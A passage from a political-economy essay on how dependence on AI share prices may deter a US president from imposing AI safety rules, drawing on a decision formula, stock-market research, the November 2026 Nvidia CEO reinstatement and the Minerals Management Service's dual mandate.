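On the left, *H* is the damage from an AI disaster that the rule would prevent, *P* is the chance that the disaster would otherwise happen before the next election, and *k* is the share of the prevented damage that voters give credit for. On the right, *w* is the index weight of AI companies, *d* is the percentage by which the rule lowers their share prices, and *M* is the value of the shares that households own. If the yearly probability of a disaster is *p* and the election is *T* years away, then *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

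Household shareholdings of about $40 trillion and a weight of 49% come from the estimates of AI's size. The other values are invented. The disaster costs $20 trillion, voters credit the official with a quarter of the harm averted, and the rule lowers AI share prices by 5%.

| Index weight | Years to election | Yearly probability of disaster | Harm averted, credited | Market loss, blamed | Does the official act? |
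|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2 | 2% | $0.20 trillion | $0.98 trillion | No |
| 8% | 2 | 2% | $0.20 trillion | $0.16 trillion | Yes |
| 49% | 4 | 2% | $0.39 trillion | $0.98 trillion | No |
| 49% | 2 | 12% | $1.13 trillion | $0.98 trillion | Yes |
| 49% | 6 months | 12% | $0.31 trillion | $0.98 trillion | No |

The first two rows differ only in index weight. The official would impose the rule on an industry the size of Nvidia alone, at 8% of the index, but not on one with the weight of all AI companies together. With an election two years away, the official regulates the smaller industry once the yearly probability of disaster passes 1.6%, but waits until it passes 10.3% for the larger one. If the election is four years away, the threshold for the larger industry falls to 5.3%, because the official has a longer period in which to get credit for preventing a disaster. The formula leaves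 out that markets would also have longer to recover and voters longer to forget.

A rule's cost matters as much as the industry's weight. Under the first row's assumptions, the official would accept any rule that lowered AI share prices by less than about 1%. Incident reporting might well stay under that threshold, but a cap on training runs probably wouldn't.

Much of the reluctance in this example comes from *k*. A market fall appears in the news the same day, but nobody sees a disaster that did not happen. If the official counted all of the harm averted over four years, the third row would show $1.55 trillion instead of $0.39 trillion, and the rule would pass. A near miss that voters remembered could have a similar effect by increasing the credit for averting harm, even if the industry's weight did not change.

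The formula treats a dollar of share losses and a dollar of disaster damage as equally important to voters, which is doubtful, especially if people die. It also assumes that the official cares most about the next election. A president who cannot run again may care less about it, or may care about the party's candidates and a place in history. The exact thresholds therefore mean little, but the formula does show that the same official, with the same view of the danger, can regulate an industry when it is small but not when it is large.

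### Companies may exaggerate the damage

A company that wants to avoid a rule has a strong incentive to overstate what the rule would cost, because the official acts on the loss the official expects rather than the true one. If a testing requirement would lower AI shares by 0.5%, the blame in the first row would be about $0.1 trillion, and an official who knew this would adopt the requirement. If the company persuaded the same official that shares would fall by 5%, the official would reject it.

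Lindblom gave a reason to suspect that such exaggeration is common. Managers make many decisions that costs and customers don't determine, such as which technology to use or how to organize work. He thought governments could bring some of these decisions under democratic control without making production less efficient, although companies insist they need complete freedom over them. The same may be true of some safety procedures.

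A company's threat is less believable if the company would struggle to carry it out. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. Large American banks could not defy their regulators, because their future income depended on the US market. In Britain, one large bank that earned most of its money elsewhere blocked the industry-wide solution that the government preferred. A company that a country depends on therefore has less bargaining power if it depends equally on that country. American AI developers raise money, sell services and build data centres in the United States. They would struggle to leave, so a threat to move abroad would probably be weaker than the size of the industry suggests.

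Even when officials correctly judge that a company won't carry out its threat to leave, its shareholders may still sell. Woll (2016) found that differences in lobbying could not explain why bank rescues varied from country to country, and that the financial industry had the most structural power where it remained collectively inactive and left the government to stabilize the economy. If the same holds for AI, an official who sees through every warning from the companies still has to worry about investors, who may sell because they believe the exaggerated estimates. Share prices should recover once the rule proves harmless, but a recovery after the election is little help.

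Officials can reduce this problem by working out the costs themselves, as the Bank of England's role in the British reforms suggests. A government unit that already tests frontier models would know how long a test takes and what it delays. But an administration can also exaggerate the danger to the economy for its own purposes, and a president who already dislikes regulation has no reason to check a figure like Sacks's.

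### Dependence also raises the cost of an AI disaster

Economic dependence on AI could also give a government a reason to regulate it, though the decision rule so far includes dependence only as a reason to hold back. If a disaster destroyed confidence in AI, an economy that depended on the industry would suffer more than one that did not, so its government might regulate AI to prevent such a disaster.

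Suppose a disaster would halve AI share prices, on top of the $20 trillion of direct damage. At a weight of 49%, households would lose a further $9.8 trillion. The decision rule becomes

*k* × *P* × (*H* + *w* × *D* × *M*) > *w* × *d* × *M*

where *D* is the fall in AI shares after a disaster, here 50%. In the first row of the table, the credited harm rises from $0.20 trillion to $0.30 trillion. That is still well short of the $0.98 trillion of blame.

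Index weight now appears on both sides, so greater dependence makes the official more willing to adopt the rule if *k* × *P* × *D* is larger than *d*, and less willing if it is smaller. With the values from the first row, dependence strengthens the case for rules that lower AI shares by less than about 0.5% and weakens the case for rules that lower them by more. If the yearly probability of disaster is 12% instead of 2%, this threshold rises to 2.8%.

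In this simple version, dependence on AI never leads an official to accept a rule they would otherwise refuse, because they would adopt any rule below the dividing line even if the AI industry were tiny. Dependence can have that effect only if the official has some other reason to refuse, such as a dislike of regulation or a debt to a donor. In that case, a cheap precaution becomes more valuable as the industry grows, and at some point its value outweighs the official's reluctance.

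Share prices might reflect part of a rule's benefit. If investors believed that a rule removed a 4% chance of losing half their money, that protection would be worth about 2% of the share price, and the market would fall by that much less when the government announced the rule. A sharp drop on news of regulation suggests that investors doubt either the danger or the rule's ability to reduce it. Even investors who take the danger seriously have little financial reason to count harm to people who own no AI shares, so their approval is a poor test of whether a rule is worthwhile.

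Block's theory gives some support to the idea that dependence can be protective. He thought that state managers take a broader view of the economy than individual companies do, and can therefore adopt measures that help business in the long run even though business resists them. But he also thought that short-sighted investors usually prevent such major reforms until a war or a depression weakens their veto. The government would have to take precautions against an AI disaster before it happened, while the boom still gave investors their greatest influence.

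## How share prices reach a president's decisions

Presidents tend to be more popular when share prices are rising, and their parties do somewhat better where more people own shares. Both effects are modest, and the Republicans lost heavily in the November 2026 midterms despite a long boom in AI shares. So if President Trump refuses to regulate AI because he fears a market fall, he is probably not worried only about votes. He may also worry about spending and investment, or see the stock index as a measure of his own success.

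### Approval ratings and votes

Fauvelle-Aymar and Stegmaier (2013) compared Gallup's quarterly presidential approval ratings from 1960 to 2011 with an index of US share prices. They allowed for the state of the economy, the popularity of newly elected presidents, and political events such as scandals. Approval rose with share prices, but it responded more strongly to changes in how fast prices were rising. If the index gains 5 points in one quarter and 15 in the next, the gain has grown by 10 points, which they found added 2.8 percentage points to approval. This implies that a president loses support when share prices keep rising but more slowly than before.

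This gives a rough idea of how much approval a president might lose over a safety rule. When the study's index is near 100, its 2005 level, a 5% fall in AI shares would lower the whole market by about 2.4% and the president's approval by about 0.7 percentage points. The president might regain some of that approval in the next quarter, because a market that returns to its usual growth after a fall is accelerating.

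The average has some large exceptions. Gallup found no consistent link between Ronald Reagan's approval and the Dow. The crash of October 1987 barely affected his ratings, and the Iran-Contra scandal lowered them while share prices were still rising.

It is also hard to tell which way the influence runs, since investors may buy shares because they expect a particular party to win. Crane, Koch and Lin (2024), in *Real Effects of Markets on Politics*, got around this by comparing counties within the same election:

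1. They estimated how heavily each county's residents invest in shares from the proportion of their income that comes from dividends.
2. They combined this with the market's return, after inflation, over the four years before each presidential election from 1992 to 2020.
3. They tested whether good returns helped the president's party more in counties with more shareholders.

Good returns did help more in those counties, even after the researchers accounted for GDP growth, wages and unemployment. Investors' expectations about the national winner would not easily explain that difference between counties.

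To show the size of the effect, Koch and Lin estimated what would have happened in 2008 if share returns had been as strong as in 1997–2000. John McCain, the candidate of the president's party, might have won 242 more counties and five more states, with a total of 86 electoral votes. He would still have lost to Barack Obama, by 279 electoral votes to 259. The president's party also lost the White House in 2000, despite those strong returns.

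*The Impact of Earnings Season on Election Day* similarly found that, over five presidential elections, voters who owned shares were more likely to back the incumbent after good news about company profits. So the effect seems real, but it could decide only a fairly close election.

### Retirement savings and Trump accounts

In 2022, 58% of US households owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. But the Federal Reserve estimates that the wealthiest 10% of households held close to 90% of all household stocks and mutual funds in 2025, not counting workplace pensions.

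Most people who own shares hold them in a retirement account such as a 401(k), which workers pay into through their employer. Trump relies on this link when he talks about the market, as in a 2020 debate when he said, "When the stock market goes up it means jobs and 401ks" (quoted in The Conversation's *Why US presidents shouldn't rely on stock market performance to win votes*).

If households lost $1 trillion in such a fall and the wealthiest tenth bore 85% of it, the other 120 million or so households would lose about $1,250 each on average. Many own no shares and would lose nothing, while others would see a smaller balance in an account they do not plan to use for years. Such a loss could annoy voters, but it is much less immediate than a higher fuel bill.

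The "Trump accounts" could increase the number of people who gain when share indexes rise. A 2025 law created these investment accounts for children, and the money goes into funds that track US share indexes. The government opened about 70 million of them automatically, according to *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children* (Cirrone, 2026), though *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* (Greene, 2026) puts the figure at 60 million. Parents must claim an account to access the contributions.

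The balances in Trump Accounts are tiny so far. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) announced in December that the total had passed $9 billion, or roughly $130 for each of 70 million accounts. A 2.4% fall in the index would take about $3 from each. The accounts matter more for what Trump has promised they will become. He said the children would "end up being quite rich" by the age of 18, according to ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026). As balances grow in accounts that carry the president's name, more parents will have a reason to follow the index.

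### Spending, investment and the Federal Reserve

When share prices fall, wealthy households may spend less on restaurants, travel and building work, so people who own no shares can lose income too. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending, though household surveys suggest a much lower figure. A president would probably see the effect of reduced spending in the employment figures months after the market fall.

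Share prices can also affect business confidence. When prices drop, companies raise less money by selling new shares, and managers may treat the drop as a warning to postpone projects. The evidence for this effect is weaker. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found that Federal Reserve officials discussed the market's effect on investment much less often than its effect on household spending.

Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *The Economics of the Fed Put*, also provide some of the best evidence that policy responds to share prices. A put is a contract that lets an investor sell at a fixed price, which limits the investor's losses. The "Fed put" is the idea that the Federal Reserve does something similar for the whole market by cutting interest rates when shares fall. They tested it in four steps:

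1. They measured how much more shares earned than Treasury bills between one Fed meeting and the next. They left out the days just around each meeting and most days of emergency rate changes, when the Fed's own decisions could have moved share prices.
2. They checked whether gains and losses predicted later changes in the Fed's interest rate. Between 1994 and 2008, a 10% fall in shares predicted a rate 0.32 percentage points lower at the next meeting and 1.27 points lower after a year. Gains mostly predicted nothing, and before 1994 there was no such pattern.
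3. They compared share returns with changes in the Fed staff's forecasts. After a 10% fall, the staff lowered expected growth over the next four quarters by almost a percentage point in total.
4. They searched the minutes of 184 meetings between 1994 and 2016 and found 975 mentions of the stock market. When policymakers mentioned falling shares, rate cuts tended to follow.

The fourth step matters because bad economic news could lower both share prices and interest rates, even if the Fed ignored the market. In the minutes, 38% of the mentions of share prices were about their effect on the economy, and only 8% were about using them to predict it. The most common concern was the wealth effect on household spending. Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen found little evidence that the Fed overreacted, since its forecasts changed about as much as the market's record justified.

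The fourth step is hard to repeat for a president because the White House doesn't publish minutes of its discussions. The Fed's behaviour gives a president a reason to worry less about a fall in AI shares, because rate cuts would soften its effect. However, the Fed has less freedom to cut rates when inflation is high.

### The index as a score

Trump often cited the stock market in his first term as proof of his success. A president who thinks this way may try to protect share prices even when a fall would have little effect on jobs or votes. This motive could matter especially for a president who cannot run again. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) argues that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own, and the campaign for safety rules as an attempt to deny him a place in history.

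Investors call the expectation that Trump will support the market the "Trump put". Peck (2026), in *It's still Trump's stock market*, mentions that Trump has repeatedly reversed decisions that had made share prices fall, and that he played a part in the return of Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. The reversals are better evidence that share prices affect his decisions than his boasts about a rising market are, because a president gives up nothing by boasting.

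### Bonds and shares in the April 2025 tariff pause

The best-known reversal came after Trump announced tariffs on almost every trading partner on April 2, 2025. The S&P 500 lost about 12% in the next four trading days. On April 9 he suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, although he kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on China. The index rose 9.5% that day.

The bond market also came under strain. When share prices crash, investors usually buy US government bonds as a safe alternative, which raises bond prices and lowers their yields, the annual return a buyer earns. Investors did this at first, but then they began selling bonds too. The yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 4% on April 4 to about 4.5% early on April 9. Higher yields make government borrowing more expensive and also raise mortgage rates.

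The timing suggests that bonds mattered more than shares. Trump held out through the steepest share losses, and over the weekend he compared the tariffs to medicine. He announced the pause soon after bond yields jumped. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people had become "a little queasy". But share losses were also growing, and business leaders were warning of a recession, so the bond market may only have been the last of several pressures.

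This makes the episode a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears. If AI shares fell on news of a safety rule, investors would probably move money into government bonds, which would lower the government's borrowing costs. The president would then not face the rise in borrowing costs that seems to have mattered most in April 2025. Those costs might rise if AI companies defaulted on their debts and lenders had to sell government bonds to raise cash, but few safety rules would cause that.

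### Krugman's argument that Trump needs the boom

After the "hoax" posts of September 2026, the economist Paul Krugman, a frequent critic of Trump, applied the dependence claim to the president. In *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*, Krugman (2026) argues that Trump defended AI, despite the position's unpopularity, because little else in the economy was going well. Tariffs had raised prices without producing the promised jobs, and the Iran war had pushed diesel above $6 a gallon. AI was still producing an investment boom and supporting share prices, and officials such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were claiming that it would also end inflation and repair the budget.

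If Krugman is right, Trump should defend AI more strongly as the rest of the economy gets worse. The harsher tone of his September posts fits this prediction. But he already opposed AI rules as a candidate, so economic need explains at most why he became more insistent.

Krugman also ends by calling the boom "a huge liability" for Trump. If so, a president who wanted votes should have distanced himself from it. The argument works only if Trump misjudged the public, cared more about share prices than votes, or had some other motive, such as the two Krugman mentions, overconfidence and the Trump family's financial stakes in the industry. Basu lists the booming market as only one of several attractions, along with rivalry with China and the attention of technology executives.

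Even if Trump does need the boom, that explains opposition to a slowdown much better than opposition to cheap rules such as incident reporting.

### The polls and the midterms

Public opinion pushed the other way. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

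A president can't tell from these answers how voters would react to a particular rule. Most adults in the same survey also wanted the government to prioritize economic growth, and the published results don't include a question about how much growth or retirement savings they would give up for safety. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI, with 23% of respondents trusting the Democrats more, 21% trusting the Republicans more, and 39% trusting neither.

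The midterms on November 3 showed that an AI issue could affect votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they mostly stayed with their party. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat with the support of people who opposed local data centres and people who rated the economy badly (CBS News, 2026). However, opposing a local data centre does not imply support for testing frontier models, and some of these voters may have backed Democrats because of prices.

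On November 5, two days after the midterm vote, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 5.5%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, attributed the fall to fear that a Democratic Congress and the states would act against AI and data centres. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, pointed to newly elected Democratic governors who might pause construction.

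A 4.4% fall would cost US households almost $1.8 trillion, far more than the hypothetical 5% fall in AI shares would. But that figure is a poor estimate of what a safety rule would cost, because investors were worried about construction pauses as well as rules for AI companies. Shares had also risen sharply on November 4, when investors already knew much of the election result. EconoTimes noted that doubts about the value of AI companies contributed to the fall.

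Judging by Trump's actions, the stock market influenced him more than the polls did. He still opposed binding rules going into the election, even though his approval on AI was low and most of his party's supporters were concerned about it. When AI shares fell after the election, he intervened at Nvidia within three weeks. His refusal to regulate is weaker evidence than the intervention, because he would also have ignored the polls if he sincerely thought the danger was a hoax.

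Years of share gains did not protect the president's party with voters, who seem to have had different priorities. That could have freed Trump to care less about the market. In early November, analysts at the bank ING, quoted by Peck, asked whether a weakened president near the end of his time in office would accept more market disruption. José Torres, an economist at Interactive Brokers, thought then that the Trump put had gone "for now", but said it was back after the Nvidia intervention.

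## The president's intervention at Nvidia in November 2026

In November 2026 President Trump persuaded the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to bring back a chief executive who had resigned eleven days earlier. He later said this had prevented a market collapse. The case is direct evidence that a fall in one AI company's share price can lead a president to intervene. But Trump also gave other reasons for acting, and he was influencing a company's choice of leader during a security inquiry, not deciding on a safety rule.

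### From resignation to reinstatement

Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after news reports about his personal relationships, including one with an executive at a Singapore technology company whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied the allegation, and Huang maintains that he does not believe it, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

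Nvidia's shares had started falling before Huang resigned. On November 9 they sank over an investigation into him, while most other shares rallied (Kiplinger, *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks*). On the morning of the resignation they opened more than 14% lower, then recovered about half of the loss (Tangermann 2026, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*). The following Monday the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 626 points, or between 2% and 3%. *Nasdaq Falls 626 Points to Start Nvidia-Anthropic Week* (Dittman 2026) called that Monday the start of the stock market's biggest week of the year.

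Trump began working for Huang's return almost immediately, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). He made no progress at first. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that week that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was calling for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company.

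The effort intensified over the weekend of November 21–22, after a week of heavy selling. Vice President JD Vance took a larger part in persuading the directors, and Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also helped. On Sunday Trump posted that Huang's return would be best for the company and the country. The board reportedly met late that night, and on Monday, November 23, it announced that it had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

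Trump spoke openly about his role. He told the business channel CNBC, "I convinced them" (Gioino (2026), *'Totally involved'*). He also said that he had called into the board's meeting (CBS News, *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*). Huang later testified that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*).

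### How far shares fell and recovered

Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day of the reinstatement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 4.8%, Led by a 6.5% Surge* (2026). The S&P 500 gained 4.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 6.5% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026)). After the jump, Peck reported, Nvidia was still 21% below its November 2 level and the Nasdaq-100 was still 6% below. Nvidia must therefore have lost about 40% between November 2 and Friday, November 20, and the Nasdaq-100 about 11%. Huang's departure explains only part of these losses, because the period also includes the sell-off after the midterms and the fall on November 9.

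Nvidia's recovery accounts for only about a third of the S&P 500's gain. The company made up about 8% of the index at the start of November, and its losses had reduced that to a little over 5%. A 31% rise at that weight adds about 1.6 percentage points, so other companies accounted for the remaining 3. The index's technology sector rose 9% while its energy sector fell, which suggests that investors took Huang's return as good news for the whole AI industry.

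Some of the rise might have happened anyway. *Stock futures rebound as battered AI, chip stocks rally after sell-off* (Betz, 2026) reported early on Monday that chip and data-centre shares were already recovering. Investors often buy after a steep fall, but by then they had also had a night to react to Trump's post.

The gains faded quickly. On Tuesday, AI shares pulled the market down again even though much of the rest of the market rose (Choe, 2026, *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*). When a New York Times reporter wrote that the surge had faded, Trump attacked him online at 12:47 a.m. on Thanksgiving (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump suffers Thanksgiving morning meltdown after master plan's 'inevitable downturn'*). On November 30, the market was still down for the month.

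### The national security assurance

Before the vote, Nvidia's directors asked the government whether Huang's return would threaten national security. "And we gave them assurances at least with everything we know," Trump told CNBC, adding that the government knew a lot. Nvidia left out that qualification when it announced that the board was confident, based on input from "senior levels" of the government, that the reinstatement posed no national security risk.

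Several inquiries were still open at the time. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors was investigating whether foreign intelligence had targeted Huang, and the company said the committee would complete its investigation. Nvidia also promised to keep cooperating with government investigations. On the day of the vote, Trump wrote that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In the same post, he said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

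The assurance may have been accurate. On December 3 a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But a lack of evidence is less reassuring before an investigation ends. The president's statement could also influence the result, since any federal official who later found a problem would be contradicting him. Lutnick's position was especially awkward because he lobbied for Huang's return while his department was responsible for enforcing export controls on Nvidia's chips.

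### The reasons Trump gave

Trump's comments and press reports point to three motives:

- Averting a market collapse. CNBC asked Trump on November 23 whether the slide in shares had influenced him. He replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." By December 1 he was saying that his support for Huang had prevented a "market collapse" (Casiano and Sorace (2026), in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang*).
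- Keeping Huang from Chinese rivals. Trump said that a Chinese company might have hired Huang, whose knowledge he considered unique. The real threat, he argued in remarks that Gioino quoted, was losing Huang and not having him in charge.
- Loyalty. Huang had advised the White House on AI and donated to Trump's ballroom project. Madhani and Rugaber reported that Trump resented seeing him lose the company he had built because of his private life.

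Trump also owned Nvidia shares, though the White House says that outside managers control his investments.

Over the next ten days, Trump put much more emphasis on the market when explaining his decision. On December 3, while Huang was testifying to the Senate, Trump posted that the country had "almost had a complete Market Collapse". He said that a fall in Nvidia alone would have been a disaster, and that he refused to be another Herbert Hoover, who was president during the crash of 1929 (Raw Story's *'I refuse to be Hoover!' Panicked Trump admits economic fears* (2026)). He may have been more open about what had worried him, but he was also defending an unpopular decision, and he could claim credit for preventing a crash that might never have happened.

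Other people's accounts give some support to the market motive. *Trump wanted to rescue the stock market with Huang return* (Gasparino, 2026) concluded from interviews with unnamed sources that the sell-off had mattered most. One executive told Gasparino that technology and Wall Street figures had spent the weekend phoning the White House on Huang's behalf. If so, the industry used instrumental power, and it worked because Trump already feared a crash. However, the article is an opinion column, and its sources may have explained the decision in a way that suited them.

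The timing of Trump's intervention is weak evidence of his motive. He started before the worst week of selling, which fits loyalty or concern about China, but Nvidia's shares had already plunged on the day Huang resigned. Bessent's change of position is more informative. In about a week, during which AI shares fell heavily, he went from demanding a shake-up to helping restore the previous chief executive. He may have been worried about the market or simply following the president's wishes.

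The inquiries were also about China, which weakens the case for the China motive. If the government had reason to worry that Chinese intelligence had targeted Huang, putting him back in charge of Nvidia might have increased the danger that Trump said he was reducing. Trump could still have sincerely believed that losing Huang would be more dangerous.

Trump has also intervened in a company's leadership without a comparable crash. In 2025 he publicly demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign, then changed his mind after the two men met at the White House. He might therefore have tried to help Huang even if Nvidia's shares had stayed flat.

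### Was the economy close to a collapse?

Rough estimates based on the wealth effect suggest that Nvidia's fall was painful for investors but far from a national disaster. If a company that makes up 8% of the index loses 40% of its value, the index falls by 3.2%. On the same assumptions as for a general fall in AI shares, US households would lose about $1.3 trillion and cut their yearly spending by about $26 billion, or 0.08% of GDP.

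If every share had fallen by 11%, as the Nasdaq-100 did, the same calculation would give a loss of about 0.3% of GDP. That fits Madhani and Rugaber's report that some economists worried growth could slow if the market kept tumbling. One of Gasparino's sources went much further, saying the country could have gone into recession "overnight". That would have required a far larger fall, or damage to lenders and data-centre construction that the calculation leaves out.

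Nobody can know how Nvidia's shares would have moved if Huang had stayed away. The company had a capable interim chief executive in Colette Kress, its finance chief, and the same customers as before, so investors might have calmed down without help. But the test of the dependence claim is whether Trump believed that a fall in one company's shares could bring down the economy.

### Criticism from both parties

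Both Republicans and Democrats criticised the reinstatement. Representative Don Bacon opposed it, while Representative Bill Huizenga and Senators John Cornyn and John Curtis questioned the security assurances, Trump's view of the espionage allegations or the board's reasoning (Mollman, in *Full List of Republicans Breaking With Trump Over Jensen Huang's Nvidia Return*). Leading Democrats signalled that they would investigate once they took control of Congress in January (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026, in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill*).

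The White House presented the decision as a success. Its communications director, Steven Cheung, said that Trump had been "totally involved" and that "we have to protect our geniuses". Some investors disapproved. Arjun Divecha of the investment firm GMO wrote in an online post quoted by Peck that the intervention had weakened the rule of law and the quality of institutions, which he considered the source of America's higher long-term returns. If he is right, rescuing share prices in this way may lower them in the long run.

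The criticism continued at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3. Its Republican chair, Tim Scott, told Huang he did not care how indispensable anyone thought Huang was (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said a main question was why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of security. A White House spokesman replied that the administration had consistently wanted the most advanced chips to go to American companies, not Chinese shell companies. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

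### From a boardroom to a safety rule

The intervention angered members of Trump's own party and exposed him to the charge of being soft on China. A president willing to accept that political damage to reverse a fall in AI shares would probably hesitate to cause one by regulating AI.

How much Trump would hesitate to regulate AI depends on the rule. When he intervened, Nvidia's shares had lost about 40%, and he could see a single, quick remedy. Few safety rules would do nearly as much damage, so the case is better evidence of how he would likely respond to a cap on training runs than to incident reporting. He also did not have to give up any protection against dangerous AI models to get Huang back, so his decision does not show how he would weigh such a protection against share prices.

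The security inquiry is the closest parallel to regulation. In his December 3 post, Trump said the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and should end if it found nothing important. He then warned of financial collapse. Presidents rarely use the economy's dependence on a company so openly as a reason to limit scrutiny of it. Still, he did not call for an immediate end to the investigation, and there is no public evidence that any agency dropped an inquiry because of the market.

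Members of Congress faced the same falling market and pressed ahead anyway, possibly because voters blame a president for a crash more readily than they blame a senator. If so, economic dependence would restrain the executive more than the legislature. But the senators were also dealing with suspected Chinese espionage, on which both parties want to look tough. They might be more cautious about a safety rule that lowered AI share prices if they had no foreign opponent to blame.

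## When the state earns money from the industry it regulates

When a government earns money from an industry, a safety rule that shrinks the industry also reduces the government's revenue. American offshore oil and Japanese tobacco both brought in large public revenues and had weak safety rules, though it is hard to show in either case that the revenue caused the weak rules. The US government now has a similar interest in AI. It owns just under a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and takes a cut of Nvidia's sales to China. In 2026, President Trump also spoke favourably about public stakes in AI developers.

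### Taxes, shares and dual mandates

Any government that taxes profits already has this interest to some degree. The US corporate tax rate is 21%. If the government also owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, its total claim on the company's taxable profit is

0.21 + *s* × (1 − 0.21)

because shareholders can claim only what is left after tax. A 5% stake raises the government's claim from 21% to about 25%, and a 50% stake raises it to 60.5%. A small shareholding therefore adds less to the existing interest than one might expect, at least once the company makes a taxable profit.

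Owning shares in AI companies can influence officials more than collecting taxes from them does. If a rule drives investment out of AI and into other industries, the government can tax the profits there instead, but it can't recover the loss on its AI shares. The loss is also easy to see, since anyone can multiply the number of shares by the day's price. Voters are more likely to hear about a $1 billion loss on a public shareholding than about a $1 billion drop in tax receipts a few years later.

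The finance ministry has the strongest reason to protect the revenue a state earns from an industry it regulates. A separate safety regulator can at least argue for a costly rule without worrying about its own income. A dual mandate removes that separation by making one public body police an industry's safety while also promoting the industry or earning money from it. The same managers are then responsible for the revenue and for deciding whether to delay a project for a safety check.

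### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, both collected revenue from offshore oil companies and regulated them. It leased them the seabed, collected royalties, issued drilling permits and enforced safety rules. *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) quotes Interior Secretary Ken Salazar as saying that the agency had collected over $210 billion, which included revenue from coal and other resources on land.

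On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. A national commission blamed the companies for most of the mistakes but also found serious gaps in the regulation. Its co-chairs told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (2011) that no federal rule specified how to carry out a negative pressure test, which checks whether the cement in a well is holding back oil and gas. The crew had misread the results. In 2000, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had also told companies to have a backup way of triggering the blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should seal a well in an emergency, but it let them decide how. At a U.S. House hearing in July 2010, committee chair Edolphus Towns said the agency had essentially let the industry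 police itself for a decade.

The commission linked this record to money, saying in its report that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*). Graham said that the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The co-chairs were a little more careful in their testimony. They said that political demand for lease revenue often combined with industry pressure for faster permits, but they didn't name a safety rule that the agency rejected to protect royalties.

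The researcher Christopher Carrigan thinks that most commentators have overstated the conflict inside the agency. The Regulatory Review summarizes his evidence:

- The MMS already kept its two functions apart. Revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, and most of the regulators worked near the Gulf.
- The worst misconduct, including gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships with their employees, mostly involved a revenue unit that did not regulate drilling.
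- The regulators had trouble passing production data to the revenue staff. If anything, Carrigan argues, this means that regulation got in the way of revenue collection.
- Congress spent years criticizing how the agency collected revenue and paid little attention to how it regulated.

Carrigan found that federal agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, but this could be because such agencies are harder to run. He puts more of the blame on Congress, presidents and a public that wanted more domestic energy.

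The revenue figures support Carrigan's explanation. Offshore energy brought in about $6.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*. That was roughly 0.3% of federal revenue, while offshore projects supplied 26% of the country's oil production, so a president had much more reason to worry about oil supplies than about royalties. If his explanation is right, the MMS is better evidence for the influence of economic dependence in general than for a special influence of public revenue.

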